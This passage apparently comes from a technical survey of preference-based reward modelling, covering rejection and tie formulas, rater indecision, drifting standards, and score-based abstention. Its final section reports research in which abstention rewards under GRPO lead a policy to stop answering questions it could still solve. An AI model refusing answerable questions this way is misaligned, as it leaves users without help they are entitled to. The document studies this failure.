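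This reading depends on a single sentence in the appendix, and the code may have worked differently. The reading also matters less for Sparrow than it would for a system with a cut-off at zero, because Glaese and colleagues describe the phantom's score as equal to the average reward, so a label that pushes bad replies below average is enough.

A rejection lowers every reply's score and narrows the gaps between the scores. A's score falls by 0.40 and D's by only 0.05, because the model gave A the highest probability of being picked. When the outside option is always present, the comparisons in which a reply is picked widen the gaps again by the right amount on average, so rejections don't bias the ranking as counting them as ties would.

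### Ties and rejections in one formula

Chatbot Arena has buttons for both a tie and a rejection, and Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, worked out a model that uses all four possible votes. They took the Rao–Kupper formula for ties and added an imaginary "bad" competitor with a score of zero:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}+1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

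The probability that B wins has the same formula as A's, with the two scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. (The printed formula for ties omits a term.) When $\theta$ is 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the outside-option model for two candidates.

The formula distinguishes two good replies from two bad ones even when the gap between their scores is zero. With $\theta = 3$, it predicts:

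| Scores | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 2 | 24% | 24% | 45% | 6% |
| Both −2 | 9% | 9% | 4% | 79% |

Frick and colleagues used the formula in a network that takes only the prompt as input, rather than in a reward model. The network predicts a score for each of 130 chatbots and a value of $\theta$ for that prompt. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes, then used it as a *router*, a system that sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 their best router reached first place on Chatbot Arena with a rating of 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single chatbot available to it.

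That result shows predictions for individual prompts are useful. It doesn't test the zero point, since the router only had to pick the best chatbot. The same formula would work for a reward model that scores replies, and it seems the natural choice when the interface offers both buttons.

### Why rebalancing the labels moves zero

Rejections are often much rarer than picks. Machine-learning engineers commonly balance such data by dropping examples from the larger class or repeating those from the smaller one. Rho and Lee warn against this, citing a 1977 result by the economists Charles Manski and Steven Lerman.

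Suppose the developer keeps a fraction $w_{\text{pick}}$ of the comparisons in which the rater picked a reply and a fraction $w_{\text{reject}}$ of the rejections. In the data that remain, the probability of picking candidate $i$ is

$$P'(i) = \frac{w_{\text{pick}}\,e^{r_i}}{w_{\text{reject}}+w_{\text{pick}}\sum_j e^{r_j}} = \frac{e^{r_i+c}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j+c}}, \qquad c = \log\frac{w_{\text{pick}}}{w_{\text{reject}}}.$$

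This is the outside-option formula with $c$ added to every score. If raters reject 15% of sets and the developer drops enough picks to make the two classes equal, $c$ is $\log(0.15/0.85)$, or −1.73. The sky replies A and B, with true scores of 1 and 0.5, would then get scores of −0.73 and −1.23. A system with a cut-off at zero would send neither, even though most raters would accept both.

HelpSteer2-Preference is the extreme case because it drops every rejection, which makes $w_{\text{reject}}$ zero and $c$ infinite. If a trainer still kept the outside option in the denominator, the scores would rise without limit.

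If the developer drops picks at random when rebalancing, $c$ is the same for every reply and every prompt, so the gaps between scores don't change. A developer who knows the two fractions can subtract $c$ after training and recover the original zero point, at least if the network fits the data well. Rho and Lee are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude that developers must not rebalance, and that doing so corrupts the scale of the scores as well as their offset. The more serious risk is a data-cleaning step that removes rejections at an unknown rate, or more often for some kinds of prompt than for others.

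Choosing which prompts to label also does not bias the scores. The model predicts what a rater will do given the prompt, so collecting extra labels on difficult prompts raises the overall number of rejections without shifting the scores. The bias comes from selecting comparisons based on the rater's label.

### More bad replies, fewer predicted rejections

The outside-option model shares the softmax's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it oddly predicts that adding more bad candidates makes a rater less likely to reject them all. If every candidate is bad, with a score of −1, the predicted probability of rejecting all $m$ of them is $1/(1+me^{-1})$. This is 58% for two candidates but 25% for eight, even though the eight are no better.

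In the model, each extra candidate is another chance to please the rater, as it is with near-copies of a good reply. This is partly right if the replies are bad in different ways, since a rater may not mind one of the faults. It makes no sense if all eight say the sky gets its colour from the sea, because a rater who rejects one of them will reject the rest.

A nested model can correct for this by letting the real candidates share some of their noise. The probability of rejection becomes

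$$P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\big(\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is again 1 for independent noise and near 0 for identical candidates. For candidates that all score −1, the predictions are:

| Bad replies shown | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ near 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 58% | 66% | 73% |
| 4 | 40% | 58% | 73% |
| 8 | 25% | 49% | 73% |

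Rho and Lee use the first column. Their experiment gave them no reason to question that choice, because it presented only two candidates at a time and generated the noise independently.

With real raters, the error would end up in the scores. If the $m$ candidates are near-copies, raters reject the whole set equally often whatever $m$ is, and the model can fit this only by lowering each score by $\log m$. For example, a reply that 73% of raters would accept on its own has a true score of 1. Fitted to sets of four near-copies, it would score −0.39 and be treated as unacceptable, because the policy kept writing it.

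Mixing set sizes makes this worse, because the same reply gets a different score depending on how many near-copies appeared beside it. A developer who needs a reliable zero point can show some replies alone and ask whether each is good enough. These labels give $\sigma(r)$ directly, without assuming anything about how candidates are related, and can be used to measure the error in scores from larger sets.

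### When raters raise their standards

Even a correctly fitted zero point goes out of date. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner did not change, so people kept the same order of preference but became harder to satisfy.

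The prompts don't seem to explain the trend, since adjusting for their language, content, difficulty and length only reduced it to 1.57 points. The growing number of new users doesn't explain it either, because the trend was still 1.90 points when the researchers compared each voter's own votes over time, identifying voters by a scrambled network address. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Better chatbots had probably changed what everyone expected, though it's unclear from the votes whether people had raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

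Fourteen of the pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period. Their rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of 5.3 months. In the outside-option model, this is a rise of 0.50 in $C(x)$, so a reply that scored 0.3 at the start would score −0.2 at the end. A reward model trained on labels from the whole period would have a zero point between the two, and a cut-off at zero would suit neither the early nor the late raters.

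The drift can also hide progress. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, according to ratings based on all the votes, with ties counted as half a win. Yet voters called both replies bad in 19.4% of battles in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A developer who judged the policy by the rejection rate would have concluded that it had not improved.

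Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons as a reference. They estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not involve a given model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model. This reduced the average trend across 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A reward-model team could do the same more precisely by including a fixed set of prompts and replies in every round of labelling. The change in the log-odds of rejection on that set shows how far zero has moved. Whether to correct for this shift depends on the purpose, since a product for current users should probably meet their current standard.

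They also suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability on every comparison. This would recover something the outside option loses, which is the rater's view of which bad reply is least bad. It also fits the choice model neatly. Under Gumbel noise the two answers are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

$$P(i \text{ is best, but unacceptable}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

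If the rater picks A from the sky replies but calls it unacceptable, the gradients are −0.12, +0.53, +0.32 and +0.12. They total +0.85, the same as for a plain rejection, so the scores fall just as far overall. But A's score rises slightly while the other three fall, so the best reply in a bad set is no longer the one whose score falls most.

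## Raters who cannot decide

A rater may find two replies acceptable and still not know which to pick. Suppose one explanation of why the sky is blue is accurate but uses hard words, and another is easy to follow but gets a detail wrong. One rater might press "no preference" because the difference seems trivial, another because they care a lot about both accuracy and clarity and cannot trade one against the other, and a third because they don't know enough physics to judge.

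No single loss is right for all three raters. The even-split loss for ties pulls unequal scores together, which suits the first rater. The third rater's press gives no information about the replies, so it should not change the scores. Suppose 90% of raters who can read code prefer program A to program B, a score gap of 2.20, but 60% of all raters cannot read code and press the button. If the trainer counts each press as half a vote for each program, A's share falls to 66% and the fitted gap to 0.66. Dropping the presses would fix this case, but dropping real ties can exaggerate score differences.

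A rater may abstain because two responses barely differ, or because each is much better than the other in some respect. In the second case, training the reward model to give the responses similar scores may get the overall gap right, but it treats a hard trade-off as a trivial difference. A trainer who knew how often each reason applied could weight abstentions accordingly, but the proportions vary from prompt to prompt.

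Christiano and colleagues gave raters separate buttons for "tie", if two clips looked about the same, and "can't tell", if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. On a pendulum-balancing task, the researchers expected many ties because the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" because it was off the screen. An audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) instead used one label, "Both bad / cannot judge", for wrong answers, malformed answers and items that nobody could judge reliably. That is a poor label for training, because both scores should fall when a rater rejects both answers but stay the same when the rater cannot judge.

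### What people mean when they decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. On the same 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could choose to flip a coin instead. The table shows the number of votes for the more popular patient in each question.

| Group and treatment of coin flips | More popular patient | Other patient | Share for the more popular patient |
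| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

The forced-choice result lies between the other two. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the 275 coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many undecided people therefore seem to have had a weak leaning, which an even split ignores and dropping the votes overstates. The researchers reject both treatments at p < 0.01, but their test treats votes as independent even though each person cast 15, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. People can also flip a coin deliberately to be fair to two patients, a motive that hardly applies to two chatbot replies.

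Votes on chatbots suggest a more ordinary reason, which is that some questions are easy or have objective answers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets from Chatbot Arena with about 160,000 votes in total, of which between 30% and 40% were draws. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, draws included, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Ignoring the same number of votes at random did not help.

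This is a good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally capable, but a much weaker reason not to move two replies' scores closer together, because a strong and a weak model can give equally good answers to an easy question. The 30–40% figure is close to the combined rate of ties and "both are bad" votes on the same site, so some of these draws may be rejections of both replies.

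### A person with several priorities

Flanigan and Si model the difference between indifference and conflict. In their July 2026 paper, a person has several priorities, such as accuracy and clarity, and priority $j$ has weight $\omega_j$. Let $\Delta_j$ be how strongly that priority favours A over B, with a negative value if it favours B. The model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\Delta_j,0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\Delta_j,0).$$

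The sum $v = s^+ + s^-$ is the *valence*, which measures how much is at stake. The difference $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$ is the *decisiveness*. The person is indifferent if valence is below a threshold $\tau_v$. Otherwise, the person has a clear preference if $|\kappa| \geq \tau_\kappa v$, for a second threshold $\tau_\kappa$, and is conflicted if not. The paper's example of indifference is whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Its example of conflict is a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers.

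The same decisiveness can come with any of these states. The table uses thresholds of 0.25 and the noise level from the paper's simulations.

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Valence | Decisiveness | State | Picks A if forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Indifferent | 82% |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Prefers A | 82% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Conflicted | 82% |

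The Bradley–Terry model uses only decisiveness, so it predicts the same forced choices in every row. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and each priority can be applied to a comparison without knowing what happens in other cases.

To show that people feel such conflicts, the researchers coded 20 interviews in which participants each talked through three kidney decisions. They found signs of indecision in 18. This is weak evidence of real conflict, because the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud.

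### Does this justify an indecision button?

Even if forced choices hide when raters are conflicted, a reward model may not need that information. Best-of-N sampling only requires predicting which reply people would pick, and forced choices can supply the data for that if people resolve conflicts in an unbiased way.

Flanigan and Si simulated people who are sometimes undecided but must still choose. A learning algorithm estimated a person's weights on five known features from these forced choices. When undecided, the simulated person flipped a coin, followed the most important feature that gave a clear answer, or favoured the option most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of the available benefit, but the loss in the worst single case was 17% to 39%.

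A second simulation let the person report indecision. After 100 questions, with both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had an error of 0.014 in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.34 for a learner that dropped the reports, and 0.16 when the person had to choose, even though the forced choices followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Combining indifference and conflict in one answer worked almost as well as keeping them separate.

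The gain over forced choices would probably be smaller with real raters. In the simulation, low valence always produces a report of indifference and high valence never does, so the learner can be certain from every answer which side of the threshold the valence is on, while a forced choice gives only noisy information. Real raters would not be that consistent. The simulated person also always knows enough to judge, so the finding that one button is enough doesn't extend to raters who lack knowledge.

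The simulations support offering raters the option to abstain only if the trainer has a reasonable model of when they use it. A team that offers the option and then discards the abstentions could do worse than one that forces a choice.

### What happens when the trainer drops the labels

Christiano and colleagues excluded from their database every pair that a rater called incomparable. This leaves fewer labels for training, but it doesn't bias the scores if the decision to skip a pair is unrelated to which reply the rater would have preferred, and if the network can fit easy and hard prompts separately.

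Skipping can reverse what a reward model learns when the model cannot tell easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose the model has one weight, for a confident tone, and each pair contains one confident and one cautious reply. On 1,000 easy prompts, raters would prefer the confident reply 70% of the time, because it is usually right. On 1,000 hard prompts, they would prefer it only 20% of the time, because it is usually wrong. If raters judged every pair, they would choose the confident reply in 900 of 2,000 comparisons (45%), and the model would learn a negative weight. If they skipped 10% of the easy prompts and 70% of the hard ones, at random within each group, they would choose it in about 690 of the remaining 1,200 (57.5%), and the weight would be positive.

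| Labels | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Confident reply wins | Fitted weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45% | −0.20 |
| Skipped labels dropped | 900 | 300 | 57.5% | +0.30 |

The reward model now gives confident responses higher scores, although no rater's opinion has changed. A trainer who recorded the skips could correct this by giving each remaining label on a hard prompt three times the weight of one on an easy prompt. That restores the 45% but makes the result depend heavily on 300 labels.

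Dropping undecided answers can also distort the result for a single pair. Flanigan and Si's model handles conflict with the Rao–Kupper formula for ties, using a threshold that widens as valence rises. For the clear pair in the earlier table, dropping the undecided answers raises A's share from 82% to 90%. For the conflicted pair, A's share rises to 93%, so the pair that people find harder looks more one-sided.

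Some simulated raters instead skip pairs because both options are poor. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which trains reward models on pairs of behaviour clips, discards a pair when both clips earn much less than the average reward. This removes comparisons among the worst behaviour, where a reward model might most need to learn what to penalise.

A trainer could also drop pairs on which raters disagree, but these pairs seem useful when mixed with higher-agreement ones, at least for summaries. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained each of their reward models on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. The model trained only on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. The most accurate model was trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels, and it beat the one trained on the pairs with the highest agreement.

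### When raters disagree with one another

Even when every rater makes a confident choice, a pair can remain undecided because the raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined individual raters' labels in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair. Raters preferred different replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight.

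The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and a pair of replies could fall into several. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, an unclear prompt to 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies to 14% and 24%. Other causes included taste, technical complexity and whether or how to refuse a request. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects people's differing preferences rather than rater mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the replies and didn't ask the raters. Their final check covered 50 pairs per dataset.

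They then tested whether reward models could detect the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. For a model that gives each reply a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a prediction of disagreement. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a pair with strong disagreement as more divided than one of the other pairs, so random guessing would score 0.50.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
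| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance per reply | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probabilities of each grade | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than chance at detecting divided pairs, even when trained on every rater's label. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Predicting a variance as well as a mean improved detection without reducing accuracy. Like valence in Flanigan and Si's model, the variance can distinguish a trivial difference from a contested one when the gap is the same. But detection scores of 0.58 to 0.65 are still too low for a trainer to rely on.

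AI judges have a similar problem even when they can declare a tie. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard chatbot-comparison prompt named a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided human raters and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models the option of a coin flip when deciding who should receive a kidney, and warns that their behaviour can convey more confidence than people express. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore hide indecision without resolving it.

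### Answers with no preference behind them

A person may also disagree with their own earlier answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (April 2026) that raters often answer without having a preference because the task requires an answer. Survey researchers have known this for decades, and adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as ratings with no preference behind them and 14 as preferences that people made up on the spot. These counts depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the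 exchange.

The evidence also covers grades, which early RLHF teams avoided because people gave them inconsistently. Someone who gives a greeting a 10 and later gives the same greeting 100 might still choose consistently between two greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete replies can be a more direct task, especially when one is clearly better.

Removing inconsistent raters also shifts the results. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms interprets this as a bias towards permissiveness among inconsistent raters. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to the maximum of 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

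### The case for making raters choose

In the kidney survey, people chose the coin-flip option for 30% of their answers. A trainer who drops such answers wastes nearly a third of the labelling budget, even though the same people would probably have revealed a leaning if forced to choose.

The option to abstain also lets raters avoid work. Christiano and colleagues asked theirs to minimise "can't tell" responses unless they were truly confused, and Nvidia's team left out a tie option for a similar reason. Flanigan and Si assume honest reports in their simulations and list effort avoidance among the limitations. The concern is reasonable, but none of these teams measured how often raters abstain to avoid work.

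A rater could instead pick a reply first and then mark the choice as trivial, conflicted or a guess. This records both which reply the rater leaned toward and why it was hard to decide, but it takes an extra click, and a tired rater may mark everything as a guess. A developer can check for that by mixing in pairs that earlier raters all agreed on. A rater who often marks those as guesses either lacks the knowledge for the task or isn't reading the replies.

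## Using the score to decline an answer

The simplest way to decline an answer is to set a cut-off score and have the system send the best reply only if the reward model scores it higher.

### GopherCite's global cut-off

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested this on GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter language model that supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. They sampled up to 64 candidates per question and kept the one that a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. If that score fell below a threshold, which was the same for every question, the system replied "I don't know".

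Raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation was enough to verify it. On short factual questions, 80% of answers were good when GopherCite answered every question, and over 90% were good when it answered 70% of them. On questions that needed an explanation, the figure rose from 67% to over 80%. A threshold on the reward model's score worked better than a threshold on the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

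The cut-off also withheld many good answers. Out of 100 factual questions, answering all of them gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. Answering only 70 gives 63 good and 7 bad if 90% of those are good, so the 30 withheld answers include 17 good ones and 13 bad ones. For the explanations, the 30 withheld answers include 11 good ones and 19 bad ones. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margin of error is roughly five to seven points at a 70% answering rate.

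A score cut-off also can't filter out mistakes that the raters' criteria allow. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

### Why one cut-off may not suit every prompt

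The predicted comparisons depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves them unchanged. Suppose the system sends only replies that score above 1. If the best reply about the blue sky scores 1.5 and the best reply about a drug dose scores 0.5, it sends only the reply about the sky. Adding 2 to every score on the drug prompt would raise its best reply to 2.5, and the system would send that reply too.

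GopherCite's threshold probably worked because its reward model learned from comparisons and also from predicting, for each reply on its own, whether raters would call it plausible and supported. This second task made up half of the loss. It doesn't fix the zero point of the preference score, but it trains the same network to recognise good answers across questions. The test questions were also similar, so the zero point was less likely to differ much between them. A general chatbot has to handle poems, code and medical advice, where people's standards vary much more.

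The outside option deals with the problem more directly by giving a cut-off at zero the same meaning for every prompt, if the network has learned the scores accurately.

### How more samples let more bad replies through

No network learns the scores perfectly, and best-of-N makes the errors matter more because it favours replies that the reward model has overrated. Rho and Lee define a *false acceptance* as a winning reply whose fitted score is above zero although its true score is below zero. They argue that on hard prompts, where the policy rarely writes an acceptable reply, false acceptances become more common as N grows. If the good candidates stay the same, adding a bad one can never remove a false acceptance, because the new candidate either loses and leaves the winner unchanged or becomes the new bad winner.

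Suppose the reward model wrongly scores 5% of bad replies above zero, and any good reply in the set scores higher than all the bad ones. The table shows how often the system sends a bad reply.

| Samples | No good replies | 1% of replies good | 5% of replies good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| 16 | 56% | 48% | 25% |
| 32 | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| 64 | 96% | 51% | 4% |

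If the policy can never write a good reply, each extra sample is another chance for the reward model to make a mistake. If it sometimes can, the risk rises at first and then falls, because a large enough set will usually contain a good reply. The argument that more samples increase the risk therefore holds only up to some number of samples N, which depends on how hard the prompt is.

### Batches and a rising cut-off

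Rho and Lee propose generating the replies in batches, for example two batches of 16 instead of 32 at once. After each batch, the system compares the score of the best reply so far with a cut-off. If the score passes, the system sends that reply and stops generating more. If no reply has passed after the last batch, the system can withhold an answer.

The cut-off rises with the number of replies generated so far. Let $\tilde F(s)$ be the share of replies to hard prompts that score $s$ or less. The best of N independent replies scores $s$ or less with probability $\tilde F(s)^N$, so the cut-off $\tau_N$ solves

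$$\tilde F(\tau_N)^N = \tilde F(0).$$

This keeps the chance of accepting a reply to a hard prompt the same as for a single reply with a cut-off at zero. If the solution is negative, the method uses zero.

To find hard prompts, the researchers generated 150 replies to each of 500 prompts. They called a prompt hard if a statistical test at the 1% level rejected the hypothesis that more than 5% of its replies were acceptable. With 150 replies, a prompt counts as hard only if at most one reply scores above zero, so $\tilde F(0)$ is at least 149/150, or 0.9933. With $\tilde F(0) = 0.9933$, the cut-off for 32 replies is the score at which $\tilde F$ equals $0.9933^{1/32}$, or 0.99979. Only about one hard-prompt reply in 4,800 scores higher. In the experiment, this cut-off was 0.748, compared with 0.260 for four replies and 0.599 for 16. According to the outside-option formula, 68% of raters would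 accept a reply that scored 0.748.

Such an extreme cut-off is hard to estimate because, even if all 500 prompts had been hard, at most about 16 of the 75,000 replies would have scored above it. The formula also doesn't account for the repeated checks. With two batches of 16, the chance that a hard prompt passes neither check is $\tilde F(0)^{1.5}$, so hard prompts are accepted about 1.5 times as often as intended. With eight batches of four, they are accepted about 2.7 times as often.

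### The test on film reviews

The researchers tested the method with the 270-million-parameter policy and simulated raters described earlier. In that setup, a good reply is a positive continuation of a film review. With best-of-N and a cut-off at zero, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. The rising cut-off reduced them to 63.

| Method, up to 32 replies | False acceptances | Acceptable replies withheld | Share of replies sent |
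| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 32, cut-off at zero | 210 | 74 | 87% |
| Two batches of 16, cut-off at zero | 225 | 73 | 87% |
| Two batches of 16, rising cut-off | 63 | 548 | 56% |

The second row shows that batching alone didn't make the system more reliable. It saved time, reducing the average from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds per prompt, while the higher cut-off reduced the false acceptances. The experiment didn't include a single batch of 32 with the cut-off at 0.748, which might have done as well. (The counts in each row of the original table add up to 2,000, although the text describes 1,000 test prompts.)

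Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible because the mean true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average probably includes replies the system would have withheld, since withholding the lowest-scoring replies should have raised it. The larger drawback is that users would never see 548 acceptable replies. For every false acceptance it prevented, the higher cut-off withheld about three additional acceptable replies. True scores in this test could range from −1 to 1, so 0.748 was a demanding standard.

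The simulated raters followed the fitted formula by design, so the experiment shows only that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The experiment also used a toy task, and the reward model's errors could be much larger on real conversations.

### "I don't know" as one of the candidates

A system can also avoid the zero-point problem by scoring an abstaining reply alongside the others, since only the gap between its score and an answer's score then matters. A developer could add "I don't know" to every best-of-N set and send an answer only if it outscores that reply by some margin. A margin of 1, for example, means about 73% of raters would prefer the answer.

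Using the score to decline an answer works only if the reward model has learned when abstaining is the better choice. To teach this, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built training data from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They paired each question with six sets of legal passages, only three of which contained the passage needed to answer it. Four language models responded to every version, producing 2,400 replies, which an AI judge labelled.

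When the necessary passage was present, an attempted answer ranked above an abstention. Two attempted answers were ranked by the judge's labels for support from the passages, correctness and completeness, in that order. When the passage was missing, an abstention ranked above any attempted answer. The researchers dropped ties, which left 1,220 pairs. In 610 of them, the rejected reply had failed to answer an answerable question, and in 347, it had answered an unanswerable one.

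The hardest unanswerable cases had passages on a related subject. The four models correctly abstained 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74% when a search method had chosen passages that resembled the question.

The researchers trained language models on such pairs with DPO and used the probability of a reply as its score, instead of adding a layer that outputs a number. This score tends to be lower for longer replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. When abstaining was right, the abstentions averaged 12 tokens and the answers 104. For the legal test, the researchers therefore averaged the log-probability over the tokens. They also rewrote many replies so that the preferred and rejected ones had similar lengths.

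| Training pairs for Ministral-8B | Accuracy on legal pairs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.3% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
| General and legal | 66.0% |
| Legal, with lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| General and legal, with lengths balanced | 84.9% |

The legal pairs were of little use until the researchers balanced the lengths. But the test pairs had gone through the same rewriting, so the trained models may have partly learned to recognise its style.

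The results on a general benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, avoid this problem. Ministral-8B preferred the abstention in 30% of the pairs with missing evidence before training, and in 78% after training on both kinds of pairs. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 74% to 93%, so it had not simply learned to favour abstentions. Skywork-Reward-8B, a public reward model that outputs a score in the usual way, preferred the abstention in only 2% of the unanswerable cases. Adding "I don't know" to its best-of-N candidates would therefore do almost nothing to stop unsupported answers.

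Franzone and colleagues measured only which of two existing replies a model prefers, so their results don't show that a chatbot trained with these scores would abstain at the right times. AI judges also supplied all the labels, though rebuilding the pairs from three other judges' labels rarely reversed which reply was preferred.

### Giving abstention a fixed reward

Developers can also train the policy itself to abstain. For questions with known answers, a common scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount $a$ for abstaining. If the policy has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward for answering is $2p-1$, so it should abstain when $p$ is below $(1+a)/2$. Raising $a$ should therefore make the policy more cautious, and lowering it should make the policy less so.

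In practice, adjusting $a$ gives little control over how often a policy abstains. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with TruthRL, a published method that uses this reward. When $a$ was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the policies answered nearly everything. Raising it to −0.9 caused an abrupt drop in coverage, the share of questions answered. Further increases had little effect in the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions.

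| Reward for abstaining | Should answer if $p$ is above | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47% | 23% | 73% |

On PopQA, coverage even rose as the reward for abstaining increased.

The training algorithm probably explains much of this. TruthRL uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each earning −1, and one abstention. If abstaining also earns −1, all five rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. If abstaining earns either −0.9 or 0, its normalised reward is +2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the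 difference in scale. So once abstaining earns more than a wrong answer, the size of its reward matters only in groups that also contain correct answers.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if nearly every reply in a group is an abstention, the normalisation erases the developer's penalty for wrong answers, and the policy learns to answer whenever $p$ is above 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, for example, the policy should instead answer only when $p$ is above 82%.

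They also show how such training can make a policy refuse everything. Let the policy answer a question with probability $\sigma(v)$, and let $m$ be the average reward for answering when abstaining earns zero. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, whose value of $v$ was $v_0$, the gradient is

$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\big[m - \beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The factor in front is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the policy stops answering, the reward for answering and the penalty that should pull the policy back both get weaker. If answering everything loses reward on average, and the questions share a few parameters, the policy can stop answering even the questions it gets right. As it does, its average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model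 stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

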